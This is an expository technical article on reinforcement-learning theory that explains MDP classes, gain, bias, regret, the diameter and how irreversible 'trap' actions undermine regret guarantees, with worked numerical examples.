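# Irreversible errors in reinforcement learning: traps, non-communicating MDPs and the recoverability assumption in regret theory

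## Markov decision processes, long-run reward and regret

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting. The learner takes an action, observes what happens and receives a numerical reward, and it tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. It does not know in advance what its actions do, so it has to try them, and some of its trials are mistakes. Some mistakes are permanent, as when a spacecraft burns the last of its fuel and cannot start again. The usual measure of how much reward a learner loses through its mistakes is regret, which is roughly the reward that the best possible behaviour collects minus the reward that the learner collects. Researchers have proved many upper bounds on regret, but *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) points out that most of them either assume an environment without irreversible errors or give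 the learner a fresh start at regular intervals.

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a)$ and rewards $r(s,a)$. At each time step the learner sees the current state $s$ and chooses an action $a$. It then receives a reward whose average is $r(s,a)$ and moves to state $s'$ with probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action. The theory below mostly concerns finite MDPs with rewards between 0 and 1, in which the learner knows the states and actions but neither the transition probabilities nor the rewards. It also concerns a single uninterrupted run, so the learner can return to an earlier state only if its actions happen to lead there.

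A policy assigns an action to each state, possibly with some randomness. A learner is more than a policy in this sense, because its choices depend on everything it has observed so far. An agent that already knows the MDP doesn't need this memory to maximise long-run average reward, because some fixed policy earns as much as any behaviour can.

### Gain and bias

That long-run average is the gain. For a policy $\pi$ and a starting state $s$,

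$$g^{\pi}(s)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{s}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value. The optimal gain $g^{*}(s)$ is the largest gain that any policy attains from $s$.

The gain is an average over an unlimited future, so any finite amount of reward does not affect it. *Optimal Regrets in Markov Decision Processes* (Boone, 2024) illustrates this with a two-state MDP. State 1 has two actions, both of which lead to state 2. The first gives a reward of 10 and the second gives none. State 2 has a single action, which gives a reward of 1 and keeps the learner in state 2. Over $T$ steps from state 1, the policy that takes the first action collects $10+(T-1)$ and the other collects $T-1$. Both totals divided by $T$ approach 1 as $T$ grows, so the two policies have the same gain even though the first collects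 10 more.

The bias records the difference. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, define it as the total by which a policy's rewards exceed or fall short of its gain:

$$h^{\pi}(s)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{s}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r_t-g^{\pi}(s_t)\big)\Big].$$

If a policy cycles through states with a fixed period, the running total may oscillate forever, and the bias is then defined as the long-run average of the running totals. In Boone's example, the first policy earns $10-1=9$ above its gain at the first step and $1-1=0$ at every later step, so its bias is 9 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. The second policy has bias $0-1=-1$ in state 1 and 0 in state 2. The expected total reward over a long run of $T$ steps is close to $T g^{\pi}(s)+h^{\pi}(s)$, where the gain is the slope and the bias is a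 constant offset.

Where chance plays a part, it is easier to get the bias from the Poisson equation, which relates each state to its possible successors:

$$g^{\pi}(s)+h^{\pi}(s)=r(s,\pi(s))+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,h^{\pi}(s').$$

Take a machine that is either running or broken. While it runs it earns 1 per step, and at each step it breaks down with probability 0.1. When it is broken, its operator can attempt a repair, which earns nothing and succeeds with probability 0.5, or wait, which earns nothing and changes nothing. The best policy is always to attempt the repair. In the long run breakdowns and repairs must balance, so if $x$ is the share of time that the machine runs, $0.1x=0.5(1-x)$. This gives $x=5/6$, and since the machine earns 1 only while running, the gain is also $5/6$. For the broken state the Poisson equation reads

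$$\tfrac56+h(\text{broken})=0+\tfrac12 h(\text{running})+\tfrac12 h(\text{broken}),$$

and hence $h(\text{running})-h(\text{broken})=5/3$. The number has a simple interpretation. A repair takes two steps on average, and during each of them the operator forgoes the usual $5/6$.

The bias span is the largest such difference between two states under an optimal policy. In the machine example it is $5/3$, so an operator who starts with a broken machine instead of a running one earns about 1.67 fewer units of reward in total, however long the horizon. Kosoy interprets a closely related quantity as the reward lost through a non-fatal error.

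### Regret, and what it means to learn

Regret compares the learner's rewards with the optimal gain. After $T$ steps from starting state $s_1$ it is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=T\,g^{*}(s_1)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t .$$

The benchmark uses the gain from the starting state, even after the learner has moved to other states. It differs slightly from the total that a fully informed player would collect in $T$ steps. In Boone's two-state example, such a player takes the 10 at once and finishes with a regret of $-9$. The discrepancy is harmless in MDPs where the learner can get from any state to any other. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, note that the best expected total in these MDPs differs from $Tg^{*}$ by at most a constant on the order of the expected travel time between the two states furthest apart.

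How fast regret grows determines whether a learner's average loss per step approaches zero. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the learner has lost about 100 units after 10,000 steps and about 1,000 after a million, so its average loss per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001 and keeps falling. If regret grows in proportion to $T$, the average loss does not approach zero. Regret that grows more slowly than $T$ is called sublinear. Expected regret is sublinear exactly when the learner's long-run average reward reaches the optimal gain, so Kosoy treats sublinear regret as the formal version of the phrase "the agent learns the environment".

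Sublinear regret is a trivial requirement on a single MDP. A program that always follows one fixed policy has bounded expected regret on any MDP where that policy is optimal, but its regret grows linearly if the policy's gain is below the optimum. The requirement is only meaningful for a class of MDPs, any one of which might be the true one. Boone calls a learner consistent if its expected regret is sublinear on every MDP in the class, and robust if even the worst case over the class is sublinear. Unlike a robust learner, a consistent one may take arbitrarily longer on some MDPs in the class than on others to bring its average regret per step close to zero.

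It is also possible to charge regret to individual actions. The gap of an action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\Delta^{*}(s,a)=g^{*}+h^{*}(s)-r(s,a)-\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,h^{*}(s'),$$

where $h^{*}$ is the bias of the best policy. For MDPs in which every state is reachable from every other, Boone shows that expected regret equals the expected sum of the gaps of the actions taken, plus a remainder no larger than the bias span. For the operator who waits beside a broken machine the gap is $\tfrac56+h^{*}(\text{broken})-0-h^{*}(\text{broken})=\tfrac56$. Twelve needless waits cost 10 units in expectation. The figure already includes every later consequence of waiting, because the bias terms account for the state in which the action leaves the machine. So in an MDP of this kind each wrong action has a fixed, finite price, and a learner has sublinear regret if the total price of its wrong actions grows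 more slowly than time.

Part of the literature discounts future rewards instead of averaging them. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 gives a reward $n$ steps ahead the weight $\gamma^{n}$. Kosoy multiplies the discounted sum by $1-\gamma$, so that the weights add up to one:

$$U(\gamma)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{n}r_n .$$

Normalised regret is the highest expected $U(\gamma)$ any policy attains, minus the learner's expected $U(\gamma)$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does normalised regret.

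No learner can be expected to bring normalised regret to zero at a fixed $\gamma$, because the first steps, when it knows least, always carry the same share of the total weight. The first ten steps carry nearly 10 per cent of the weight when $\gamma=0.99$ and about 1 per cent when $\gamma=0.999$. The discounted counterpart of sublinear regret therefore requires normalised regret to go to zero as $\gamma$ goes to 1, with $1/(1-\gamma)$ playing the role of the horizon $T$. The learner may know $\gamma$ and adjust to it, as Kosoy's algorithm does.

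The two accounts agree in the limit. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) defines the optimal bias as the limit, as $\gamma$ goes to 1, of the optimal discounted value (without the factor $1-\gamma$) minus $g^{*}/(1-\gamma)$. In Boone's example, the optimal discounted value from state 1 is $10+\gamma+\gamma^{2}+\dots$, which equals $9+1/(1-\gamma)$. Subtracting $1/(1-\gamma)$ leaves the bias of 9, and multiplying the discounted value by $1-\gamma$ gives a quantity that tends to the gain of 1.

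### Why a learner has to explore

The simplest learning problem is the multi-armed bandit, which is an MDP with a single state. Each action is an arm, as on a slot machine, and pays out at its own unknown rate. Suppose arm A pays 1 with probability 0.5 and arm B pays 1 with probability 0.6. A learner pulls each arm once and from then on pulls whichever has the higher average so far. With probability $0.5\times0.4=0.2$, arm A pays on the first try and arm B does not. B's average is then 0, while A's stays above 0 because it has paid once, so the learner never pulls B again. It loses 0.1 per step in expectation, and its regret grows linearly. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013) explain more generally in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* that a learner that treats its best estimates as exact overstates its own knowledge and stops experimenting too early.

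The remedy is to keep trying the arm that looks worse, though less and less often. In a bandit, pulling A instead of B lowers the expected reward by 0.1 at that step and has no effect on later rewards, since both arms remain available with the same payout rates. The learner can therefore make infinitely many wrong pulls without lowering its long-run average reward, as long as they become rare enough. For bandits with $k$ arms, Jaksch and colleagues cite regret bounds of order $\sqrt{kT}$, up to logarithmic factors, which no learner can improve on in the worst case. When there is a fixed difference between the best arm and the others, regret can be as low as order $\log T$.

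Two rules for deciding when to experiment dominate the theory. Under optimism, the learner considers every environment that is statistically plausible given its data, picks the one with the highest achievable reward, and acts as if it were the true one. In the example, a single failure is little evidence about arm B, so a high payout rate remains plausible and the learner soon tries B again. If B's payout rate is in fact high, the learner earns a high reward, and otherwise the new data lower the highest rate that remains plausible. UCRL2, the algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues, applies the same rule to whole MDPs. It selects the plausible MDP with the highest optimal gain and follows a policy that is nearly optimal there until it has enough new data to choose again.

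Posterior sampling plans for a randomly drawn environment instead of the most favourable one. The learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible MDPs. It draws one MDP from the distribution, computes the optimal policy for that MDP, follows the policy for a while, and updates the distribution with what it has seen before drawing again. When the distribution is broad, the draws vary and the learner tries different policies. It experiments less as the distribution narrows. Osband and colleagues trace the idea to 1933 and its use in reinforcement learning to Strens. In the bandit literature it is called Thompson sampling.

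Posterior sampling is simple, but its analysis took a long time. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) proved that, for any prior, the unmodified algorithm's regret averaged over that prior grows at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors. The result applies to learning in episodes of fixed length. The learner starts again after each episode, so a mistake cannot do damage beyond the episode in which it occurs.

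Under both rules, the learner gives up some reward now for information it can use later. Kosoy describes a small environment in which this exchange fails. In the first state, action $a$ gives reward 1 and leaves the state unchanged. Action $b$ moves the learner to a second state, where every action gives reward 0 and from which it cannot return. Once the learner tries $b$, the optimal gain available to it drops from 1 to 0, and from then on its regret rises by 1 at every step. It has learned what $b$ does but can no longer use that knowledge. The loss from $b$ equals the number of steps remaining, unlike the fixed loss from waiting beside the broken machine. The question for regret theory is then which of its guarantees still hold, and under what conditions, when a wrong action permanently lowers the reward the learner can obtain.

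## Communicating, weakly communicating and multichain MDPs

A learner can recover from a wrong action only if it can still reach states where high rewards are available. Researchers therefore classify MDPs by which states a learner can reach from which others, and each regret bound holds for one of these classes.

The definitions use terms from Markov chain theory. Under a fixed policy, an MDP becomes a Markov chain, a process that moves between states at random with no choices left to make. A state is recurrent if the chain, starting there, returns with probability 1, and transient otherwise. The recurrent states form one or more recurrent classes. A finite chain may spend some time in transient states, but it eventually enters a recurrent class, where it stays and visits every state in the class again and again. The same state can be recurrent under one policy and transient under another.

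### From ergodic to multichain

A robot moves between two rooms. In each room it can walk, which takes it to the other room with probability 0.1, or run, which does so with probability 0.5. Otherwise it stays where it is. The robot keeps visiting both rooms under any policy. This MDP is ergodic, which means that all the states form a single recurrent class under every policy. Lee and Ryu (2026), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, also require that the chain does not run through its states in a fixed cycle.

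If the robot also has a "stay" action in room 2 that always keeps it there, the MDP is no longer ergodic, because room 1 is transient under a policy that stays in room 2. The MDP is still unichain, meaning that every policy has a single recurrent class and possibly some transient states.

If the robot can also stay put in room 1, the MDP is no longer unichain. The policy that stays in both rooms has two recurrent classes, one for each room, and the robot never leaves the room it started in. But the MDP is communicating, because for any two states some policy leads from one to the other. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback*, stress the difference between "every" and "some" in these definitions. In an ergodic MDP the robot reaches every state under every policy, while in a communicating one it may have to choose the right actions.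 They consider the unichain condition too strict to be useful, since any two states in which the learner can stay put are enough to violate it. Joining two unichain MDPs with a passage in each direction generally produces an MDP that isn't unichain.

Next, add a hall where the robot starts. Every action in the hall leads to room 1, and no action in either room leads back. The MDP is no longer communicating, because the robot can't return to the hall, but it is weakly communicating. The states of a weakly communicating MDP fall into two groups. The first is a closed set, which the learner cannot leave and within which it can get from any state to any other. The second, which may be empty, contains states that are transient under every policy. Some authors call this condition weak accessibility, and *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2011) gives "single-chain" as another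 name for it.

Finally, suppose the robot can wait in the hall indefinitely. Under the policy that always waits there, the hall is recurrent, so the MDP isn't weakly communicating either. It is still multichain in Lee and Ryu's usage, which applies the term to all finite MDPs. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, use the word more narrowly, for an MDP in which at least one policy has several recurrent classes. By that definition, the two-room MDP with a "stay" action in each room is already multichain, even though the robot can always walk from one room to the other.

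Every ergodic MDP is both unichain and communicating. Neither of these properties implies the other, but each implies that the MDP is weakly communicating. Boone's two-state MDP, in which every action leads to state 2 and the learner then stays there, is unichain but not communicating, while the two rooms with a "stay" action in each are communicating but not unichain. Regret bounds have gradually come to cover wider classes. In *REGAL*, Bartlett and Tewari (2012) list earlier bounds for unichain and ergodic MDPs, followed by the bound of Jaksch and colleagues for communicating MDPs, and extend the theory to weakly communicating ones.

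"Ergodic" also has a looser meaning, common in work on safe exploration. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call an MDP ergodic if any state can be reached from any other under a suitable policy, which is the definition of communicating. They say informally that this means "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) applies the word to policies, and describes Moldovan and Abbeel's ergodic policies as those that let the agent recover from any state it visits. Jaksch and colleagues use the strict sense, in which any policy reaches every state after enough steps. In a strictly ergodic MDP, the learner therefore gets back from a bad state whatever it does next, whereas in a communicating MDP a way back exists but the learner has to find it.

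### The diameter

How long the way back takes is a separate question, and the diameter is the usual measure of it. Let $\tau^{\pi}(s\to s')$ be the expected number of steps that policy $\pi$ needs to get from $s$ to $s'$. The diameter is

$$D=\max_{s\neq s'}\;\min_{\pi}\;\tau^{\pi}(s\to s').$$

For each pair of states, the minimum is the travel time from one to the other under the fastest policy for that pair. The maximum is the longest of these times over all pairs.

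Take an MDP with a good state and a bad state. In the good state, one action leads to the bad state for certain. In the bad state, every action leads back with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise changes nothing. Let $\tau$ be the expected time to escape from the bad state. The learner always spends one step trying, and with probability $1-\varepsilon$ it is then back where it began, so

$$\tau=1+(1-\varepsilon)\,\tau,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \tau=\frac1\varepsilon .$$

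Going the other way takes one step, so the diameter is $1/\varepsilon$, which is 10 steps when $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a million when $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$. At $\varepsilon=0$ the learner never escapes and the diameter is infinite. A finite MDP has a finite diameter exactly when it is communicating.

The example also shows a weakness of the classification, which ignores how long escape takes. The MDP is communicating exactly when $\varepsilon>0$, but the chance of escaping the bad state within $T$ steps is at most $\varepsilon T$. With $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ and 1,000 steps left, that chance is at most one in a thousand, so the bad state is practically permanent for the learner.

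An infinite diameter does not necessarily mean that errors lose a lot of reward. Bartlett and Tewari describe a two-state MDP with a reward of $1-\alpha$ per step in state 1 and 1 per step in state 2. In state 1, one action keeps the learner there and the other moves it to state 2 with probability $\varepsilon$. State 2 has no exit, so the diameter is infinite, but returning to state 1 would only lower the learner's reward. A learner that starts in state 1 and tries to leave needs $1/\varepsilon$ steps on average and forgoes $\alpha$ at each of them. Its expected loss is therefore $\alpha/\varepsilon$, which is also the bias span. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the loss is 10 units of reward.

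Zurek and Chen point out that the bias span is finite in every finite MDP, even if the diameter is infinite. But a finite span does not rule out irreversible errors. In Kosoy's environment, action $b$ takes the learner from a state where it earns 1 to one where it earns nothing forever. The optimal policy earns exactly its gain at every step from either state, so the bias is 0 in both states and the span is 0, even though the learner loses all its future reward by taking $b$. The bias only measures reward relative to the gain, so it does not reflect a loss in the gain itself.

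### When the optimal gain depends on the starting state

In a communicating MDP the optimal gain is the same from every state. Let $s^{*}$ be a state with the highest optimal gain. A learner that starts in any other state can first go to $s^{*}$ and then behave optimally. If it reaches $s^{*}$ in a finite number of steps on average, it loses only a finite amount of reward on the way, which doesn't affect the long-run average. The optimal gain from the starting state is therefore at least as high as from $s^{*}$, and it can't be higher because $s^{*}$ has the highest optimal gain.

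The argument needs a policy that reaches $s^{*}$ with probability 1. The definition of communicating only guarantees a positive probability of reaching it, but in a finite MDP this is enough for such a policy to exist. One such policy chooses, in each state, an action that has some chance of bringing the learner one step closer to $s^{*}$. From any of the $S$ states, the learner then has a positive probability of reaching $s^{*}$ within $S$ steps. If $p$ is the smallest of these probabilities, a learner that fails in one block of $S$ steps has a chance of at least $p$ in the next, so it needs at most $S/p$ steps on average.

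The result extends to weakly communicating MDPs. States outside the closed set are transient under every policy. *NP-Hardness of checking the unichain condition in average cost MDPs* (Tsitsiklis, 2007) notes that a learner therefore visits them only a finite number of times. Whatever the learner does in those states, it ends up in the closed set, where every state has the same optimal gain. No action can lower the best attainable gain, so a weakly communicating MDP contains no traps.

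In a multichain MDP the optimal gain may vary. Suppose that the robot can earn 0.8 per step by waiting in the hall and at most 0.5 per step in the rooms. The optimal gain is then 0.8 from the hall and 0.5 from either room. It can also vary through chance alone. If the only action in the starting state leads with equal probability to a state that pays 1 forever or to one that pays 0 forever, the optimal gain is 0.5 at the start and either 1 or 0 a step later. Zurek and Chen give the general rule, which is that the optimal gain at a state is at least the expected optimal gain after any action:

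$$g^{*}(s)\;\ge\;\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,g^{*}(s').$$

The best action achieves equality. On average, a learner can therefore preserve or reduce its optimal gain, but not increase it.

The converse of the constancy result is false, because an MDP can have the same optimal gain from every state without being weakly communicating. Suppose that one action in the starting state leads to state A and another to state B, that neither A nor B has an exit, and that both give a reward of 1 at every step. The optimal gain is 1 from all three states, but the learner can't travel between A and B. Tsitsiklis calls such equalities "numerical accidents". If B's reward were 0.99, the optimal gain would differ between A and B. He proves that, apart from such accidents, weak accessibility is necessary and sufficient for constant optimal gain. If it holds, the optimal gain is constant for every choice of rewards.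 If it fails, there are two states, each recurrent under some policy, such that the learner can't get from the first to the second. When the second state has a high reward and every other state has a reward close to zero, the optimal gain is higher from the second state than from the first, and this inequality still holds after small changes to the rewards.

Constant optimal gain is less fragile when a one-way transition leads to better states. In Bartlett and Tewari's example, the optimal gain is 1 from both states, and the two gains stay equal under any small change in the rewards. They use this MDP to illustrate a result about weakly communicating MDPs, but it isn't strictly weakly communicating, because a policy that stays in state 1 makes that state recurrent. Removing the action that stays in state 1 would make the MDP weakly communicating and leave the bias span unchanged.

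### Testing which class an MDP belongs to

Anyone who knows the transition probabilities can easily check whether an MDP is communicating. They can draw a graph with a point for each state and an arrow from $s$ to $s'$ whenever some action in $s$ has a positive probability of leading to $s'$. The MDP is communicating if the graph is strongly connected, meaning that one can follow arrows from any point to any other. To check this, they can search from any one state, first following the arrows and then following them backwards. If both searches reach every state, the graph is strongly connected. The sizes of the probabilities make no difference as long as they are positive.

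The test for weakly communicating MDPs takes a little more work. We first find the strongly connected parts of the graph that no arrow leaves. There must be exactly one. We then check whether some policy could stay outside it forever. To do this, we group the states outside it and delete every action that might lead out of the group. We remove any state that has no actions left from the group, and repeat until nothing changes. The MDP is weakly communicating if this removes every state in the group. In the example with the hall, the group contains only the hall. If every action there leads to room 1, we delete them all and remove the hall, so the MDP is weakly communicating. If the robot can wait in the hall, that action remains and the MDP is not weakly communicating. Tsitsiklis notes that such graph methods run in polynomial time, so the work grows only moderately with the size of the MDP.

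The unichain condition is much harder to check because it must hold for every policy, and 50 states with two actions each already allow about $10^{15}$ deterministic policies. Tsitsiklis proved that detecting a violation is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast general method for it. His proof starts from 3SAT, another NP-complete problem. Given a list of clauses, each made of three statements of the form "$x$ is true" or "$x$ is false", the task is to decide whether some assignment of truth values satisfies at least one statement in every clause.

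From such a list he builds an MDP with two states, $a$ and $b$, plus a "true" state and a "false" state for each variable. In each "true" or "false" state, the policy chooses whether to go to $a$ or to $b$. From $a$, the MDP moves at random to a variable or a clause. At a variable, the policy chooses between its "true" and "false" states, and at a clause it chooses the state that matches one of the three statements. From $b$, the MDP moves at random to a variable only. A policy has two recurrent classes only if every path from $a$ leads back to $a$ and every path from $b$ leads back to $b$. For each variable, one of the two states must then lead to $a$ and the other to $b$. The states that lead to $a$ give each variable a truth value, and since the paths through the clauses must also return to $a$, these values satisfy every clause. A fast test for the unichain condition would therefore solve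 3SAT. The problem is easier in deterministic MDPs, where each action in a given state has only one possible result. Arora and colleagues cite the simple criterion that such an MDP is unichain exactly when any two cycles in its graph share a state.

All these tests require knowing at least which transitions have positive probability, and the learner starts without this knowledge. It can confirm that a transition is possible by observing it once, but no finite number of observations can prove that a transition is impossible. If an action leads to a certain state with probability 0.001, a learner that tries the action 1,000 times has a 37 per cent chance of never seeing that transition. Without other information, the learner can't confirm that a region has a way out until it has entered the region and left it.

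Being certain that a way back exists may not be enough to make a state safe to visit. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a learner that considers two MDPs equally likely. In both, it can return from a particular state, but by different routes, and it doesn't know which route is right. They regard visiting that state as unsafe, so they require a single return policy to succeed with high probability, averaged over the MDPs the learner considers possible.

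### Three reasons why an MDP fails to communicate

An MDP may fail to communicate because the learner can never reach some states, because it starts in states that it will eventually leave for good, or because it can enter a region it cannot leave, though it could have ended up elsewhere. These cases have very different consequences for the learner.

States that the learner can never reach are usually a by-product of how someone described the problem. Fruit and colleagues give an example from Breakout, an Atari game in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. A wall with a hole in the middle is a valid configuration, and a game could start from it, but no sequence of moves produces it from an intact wall. Their other example is Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine must build up momentum to climb a hill. The usual state space contains every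 combination of a position between −1.2 and 0.6 and a velocity between −0.07 and 0.07, but some of these are physically impossible. At the left boundary the car can't be moving right, because it would have had to gain that speed further left, where it can't go. Elsewhere its speed to the right can't exceed what it would reach by accelerating as hard as possible from rest at that boundary.

Fruit and colleagues treat each such state as its own small closed set, so a designer who includes these states has formally created a multichain MDP. The impossible states can't harm the learner directly, since it never enters them. They still cause difficulties because the learner can't distinguish a state it will never reach from one it hasn't reached yet. Fruit and colleagues designed their algorithm TUCRL to handle this uncertainty.

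The transient states of a weakly communicating MDP are starting states that the learner is bound to leave, such as the hall without the option to wait. Arora and colleagues observe that in a deterministic MDP with $n$ states, any learner has left these states after at most $n$ steps. Mistakes there can be impossible to correct: in Boone's example, a learner that passes up the reward of 10 in state 1 never gets another chance at it. The loss is still bounded, because every policy leads to the same closed set and so to the same optimal gain.

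A region can hold a trap only if the learner can enter it but not leave, and might have ended up elsewhere. Moldovan and Abbeel's main example is a robot helicopter learning to fly that can't recover on its own from a crash. They also mention skiing down into a valley with no lift back up. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, consider a robot arm that pushes an object off a table or out of its own reach and then can't continue the task without outside help.

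Xie and colleagues call a state irreversible if it lies in a different connected part of the MDP from the starting states. In a single run without outside help, every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so the learner crosses from reversible to irreversible states at most once. Someone who can judge individual states can find that crossing by binary search, which takes about ten judgements for a run of 1,000 steps.

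Their definition depends only on which states are connected, so it would also apply to a region with higher rewards than the one the learner left. They exclude that case by assuming that the optimal policy never leaves the part of the MDP where the learner starts. Without such an assumption, whether a region with no way out is a trap depends on the rewards. A robot that leaves the hall, where it could have earned 0.8 per step, for rooms that yield at most 0.5 has entered a trap. If the rooms yielded 0.9, the robot still couldn't return, but it would be better off for having left.

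## What makes an error irreversible

A region the learner cannot leave can be better or worse than the one it came from, so a definition of irreversible error has to compare the highest long-run reward the learner could achieve before an action with the highest it can achieve afterwards.

### Safe actions

Kosoy makes this comparison with discounted rewards. Let $V(s,\gamma)$ be the highest expected $U(\gamma)$ that any policy attains from state $s$, where $U(\gamma)$ is the discounted sum whose weights add up to one. An agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and behaves optimally from then on gets

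$$Q(s,a,\gamma)=(1-\gamma)\,r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s',\gamma).$$

As $\gamma$ goes to 1, the agent gives more weight to later rewards, and in a finite MDP both quantities approach limits, $V^{0}(s)$ and $Q^{0}(s,a)$. An action is safe, meaning it doesn't enter a trap, if no other action in the same state has a higher $Q^{0}$.

The immediate reward has weight $1-\gamma$, so it drops out in the limit, and $V^{0}(s)$ is simply the optimal gain $g^{*}(s)$. $Q^{0}(s,a)$ is then the expected optimal gain after the action. An action is safe exactly when the drop in optimal gain,

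$$\ell(s,a)=g^{*}(s)-\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,g^{*}(s'),$$

is zero. By Zurek and Chen's rule it is never negative. In Kosoy's two-state environment, action $b$ has a drop of $1-0=1$. For the robot that leaves a hall worth 0.8 per step for rooms worth 0.5, the drop is 0.3.

A safe action need not be a good one. Waiting beside a broken machine is safe because the operator can still repair it later, which keeps the optimal gain at $5/6$, but an operator who waits forever earns no reward. Kosoy makes a similar point about bandits, where every arm is safe but a learner that picks arms at random has regret proportional to $T$ unless all arms have the same mean reward.

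In a 2017 essay, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Kosoy describes catastrophic actions as those that "lose value to zeroth order in the interest rate". The interest rate is roughly $1-\gamma$, and for a patient agent

$$V(s,\gamma)\approx g^{*}(s)+(1-\gamma)\,h^{*}(s).$$

One needless wait beside the machine lowers the discounted value by about $\tfrac56(1-\gamma)$, which goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A drop in the gain stays the same size, and no later performance can offset it. The learner can't calculate the drop in advance because it doesn't know the MDP. According to *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), an untried action might lead to paradise or disaster.

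### Slow recovery and short horizons

An action counts as unsafe if it causes a loss that never ends, however small the loss per step. Suppose the robot can earn 0.8 per step in both the hall and the rooms. Leaving the hall is then irreversible but harmless. If the rooms yielded 0.799, leaving would be unsafe, although the robot would lose only one unit of reward every 1,000 steps. A temporary setback that loses 1,000 units counts as safe, even though the robot in the rooms would take a million steps to lose as much.

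This matters when recovery is slow. In the earlier MDP with a good state and a bad state, let the chance of escape from the bad state be 0.001 per step, and suppose that the learner loses 1 unit at every step it spends there. Its expected loss over an unlimited run is then 1,000 units. The bad state isn't a trap, because the optimal gain is the same in both states. Over a run of $T$ steps, the expected loss is

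$$\sum_{n=0}^{T-1}0.999^{n}=1000\,\big(1-0.999^{T}\big).$$

| Steps remaining | Expected loss in the bad state | Loss in a true trap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49 | 50 |
| 500 | 394 | 500 |
| 5,000 | 993 | 5,000 |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 50,000 |

With 500 steps left, an agent in the bad state loses nearly four fifths of the reward it would lose in a true trap. The fraction falls to a fiftieth with 50,000 steps left.

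Kosoy's measure of the loss from a non-fatal error behaves in the same way. It is the steepest slope of $V$ as a function of the discount factor, over all states and all discount factors between the agent's own and 1. Multiplying it by $1-\gamma$ gives an approximate upper bound on the normalised loss. Here the slope is 1,000. For $\gamma=0.99999$, a horizon of 100,000 steps, the bound is 0.01, or one per cent of the greatest possible reward. For $\gamma=0.998$, a horizon of 500 steps, the bound is 2, which is useless because normalised loss can't exceed 1. The actual loss is 0.67. Kosoy elsewhere calls errors of this kind quasi-traps.

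An impatient agent may enter a true trap on purpose. Suppose a machine earns 0.1 per step, and its owner can scrap it for a single reward of 1, after which it earns nothing. Keeping the machine has a normalised value of 0.1, and scrapping it has a value of $1-\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.8$ scrapping is worth 0.2, so the owner should scrap the machine at once, but above $\gamma=0.9$ the owner should keep it. Every finite MDP has a threshold for $\gamma$ above which the set of optimal actions stays the same. The actions in that set are called Blackwell optimal and are always safe.

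A similar result holds for planning over a fixed number of steps. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that a planner who looks far enough ahead chooses only actions that preserve the gain ("gain-active" actions), even when an adversary chooses the transition probabilities within limits. If we divide an action's score by the number of steps $N$, the immediate reward contributes at most $R/N$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. For large $N$, this is too little to make up for a lower gain.

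Recovery can also take a long time because the learner doesn't know how to recover. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy describes an agent that types binary digits into a terminal. The right password earns a reward, and a wrong one sends the agent back to the start. If leaving a bad region required entering a 20-digit password at such a terminal, an agent that knew the password would leave in 20 steps. An agent that didn't know it would have to try about half of the roughly one million possible passwords on average, which would take around ten million steps. The diameter of this MDP would still be only a few dozen steps, because the diameter is calculated for an agent that already knows the way.

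### Catastrophes that happen by chance

An action may be fatal only some of the time. If a robot can earn 0.8 per step forever, an action that destroys it with probability 0.01 and otherwise changes nothing lowers its expected optimal gain by $0.01\times0.8=0.008$. Even a tiny probability of destruction makes the action unsafe, unless the action also offers a chance of reaching a better region that makes up for the loss.

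Small drops add up over a run. By the definition of $\ell$, the expected optimal gain after each step is the optimal gain before it minus the drop. Adding up the first $T$ steps gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g^{*}(s_{T+1})\big]=g^{*}(s_1)-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

From step $T+1$ onwards, the learner's expected long-run average reward can't exceed the left-hand side. A learner that runs forever can therefore have sublinear expected regret only if the expected sum of the drops is zero, which means that it almost surely never takes an unsafe action. It may still wait beside the broken machine infinitely often, as long as the waits become rare enough. If the learner knows the horizon and adjusts to it, the expected sum only has to go to zero as the horizon grows.

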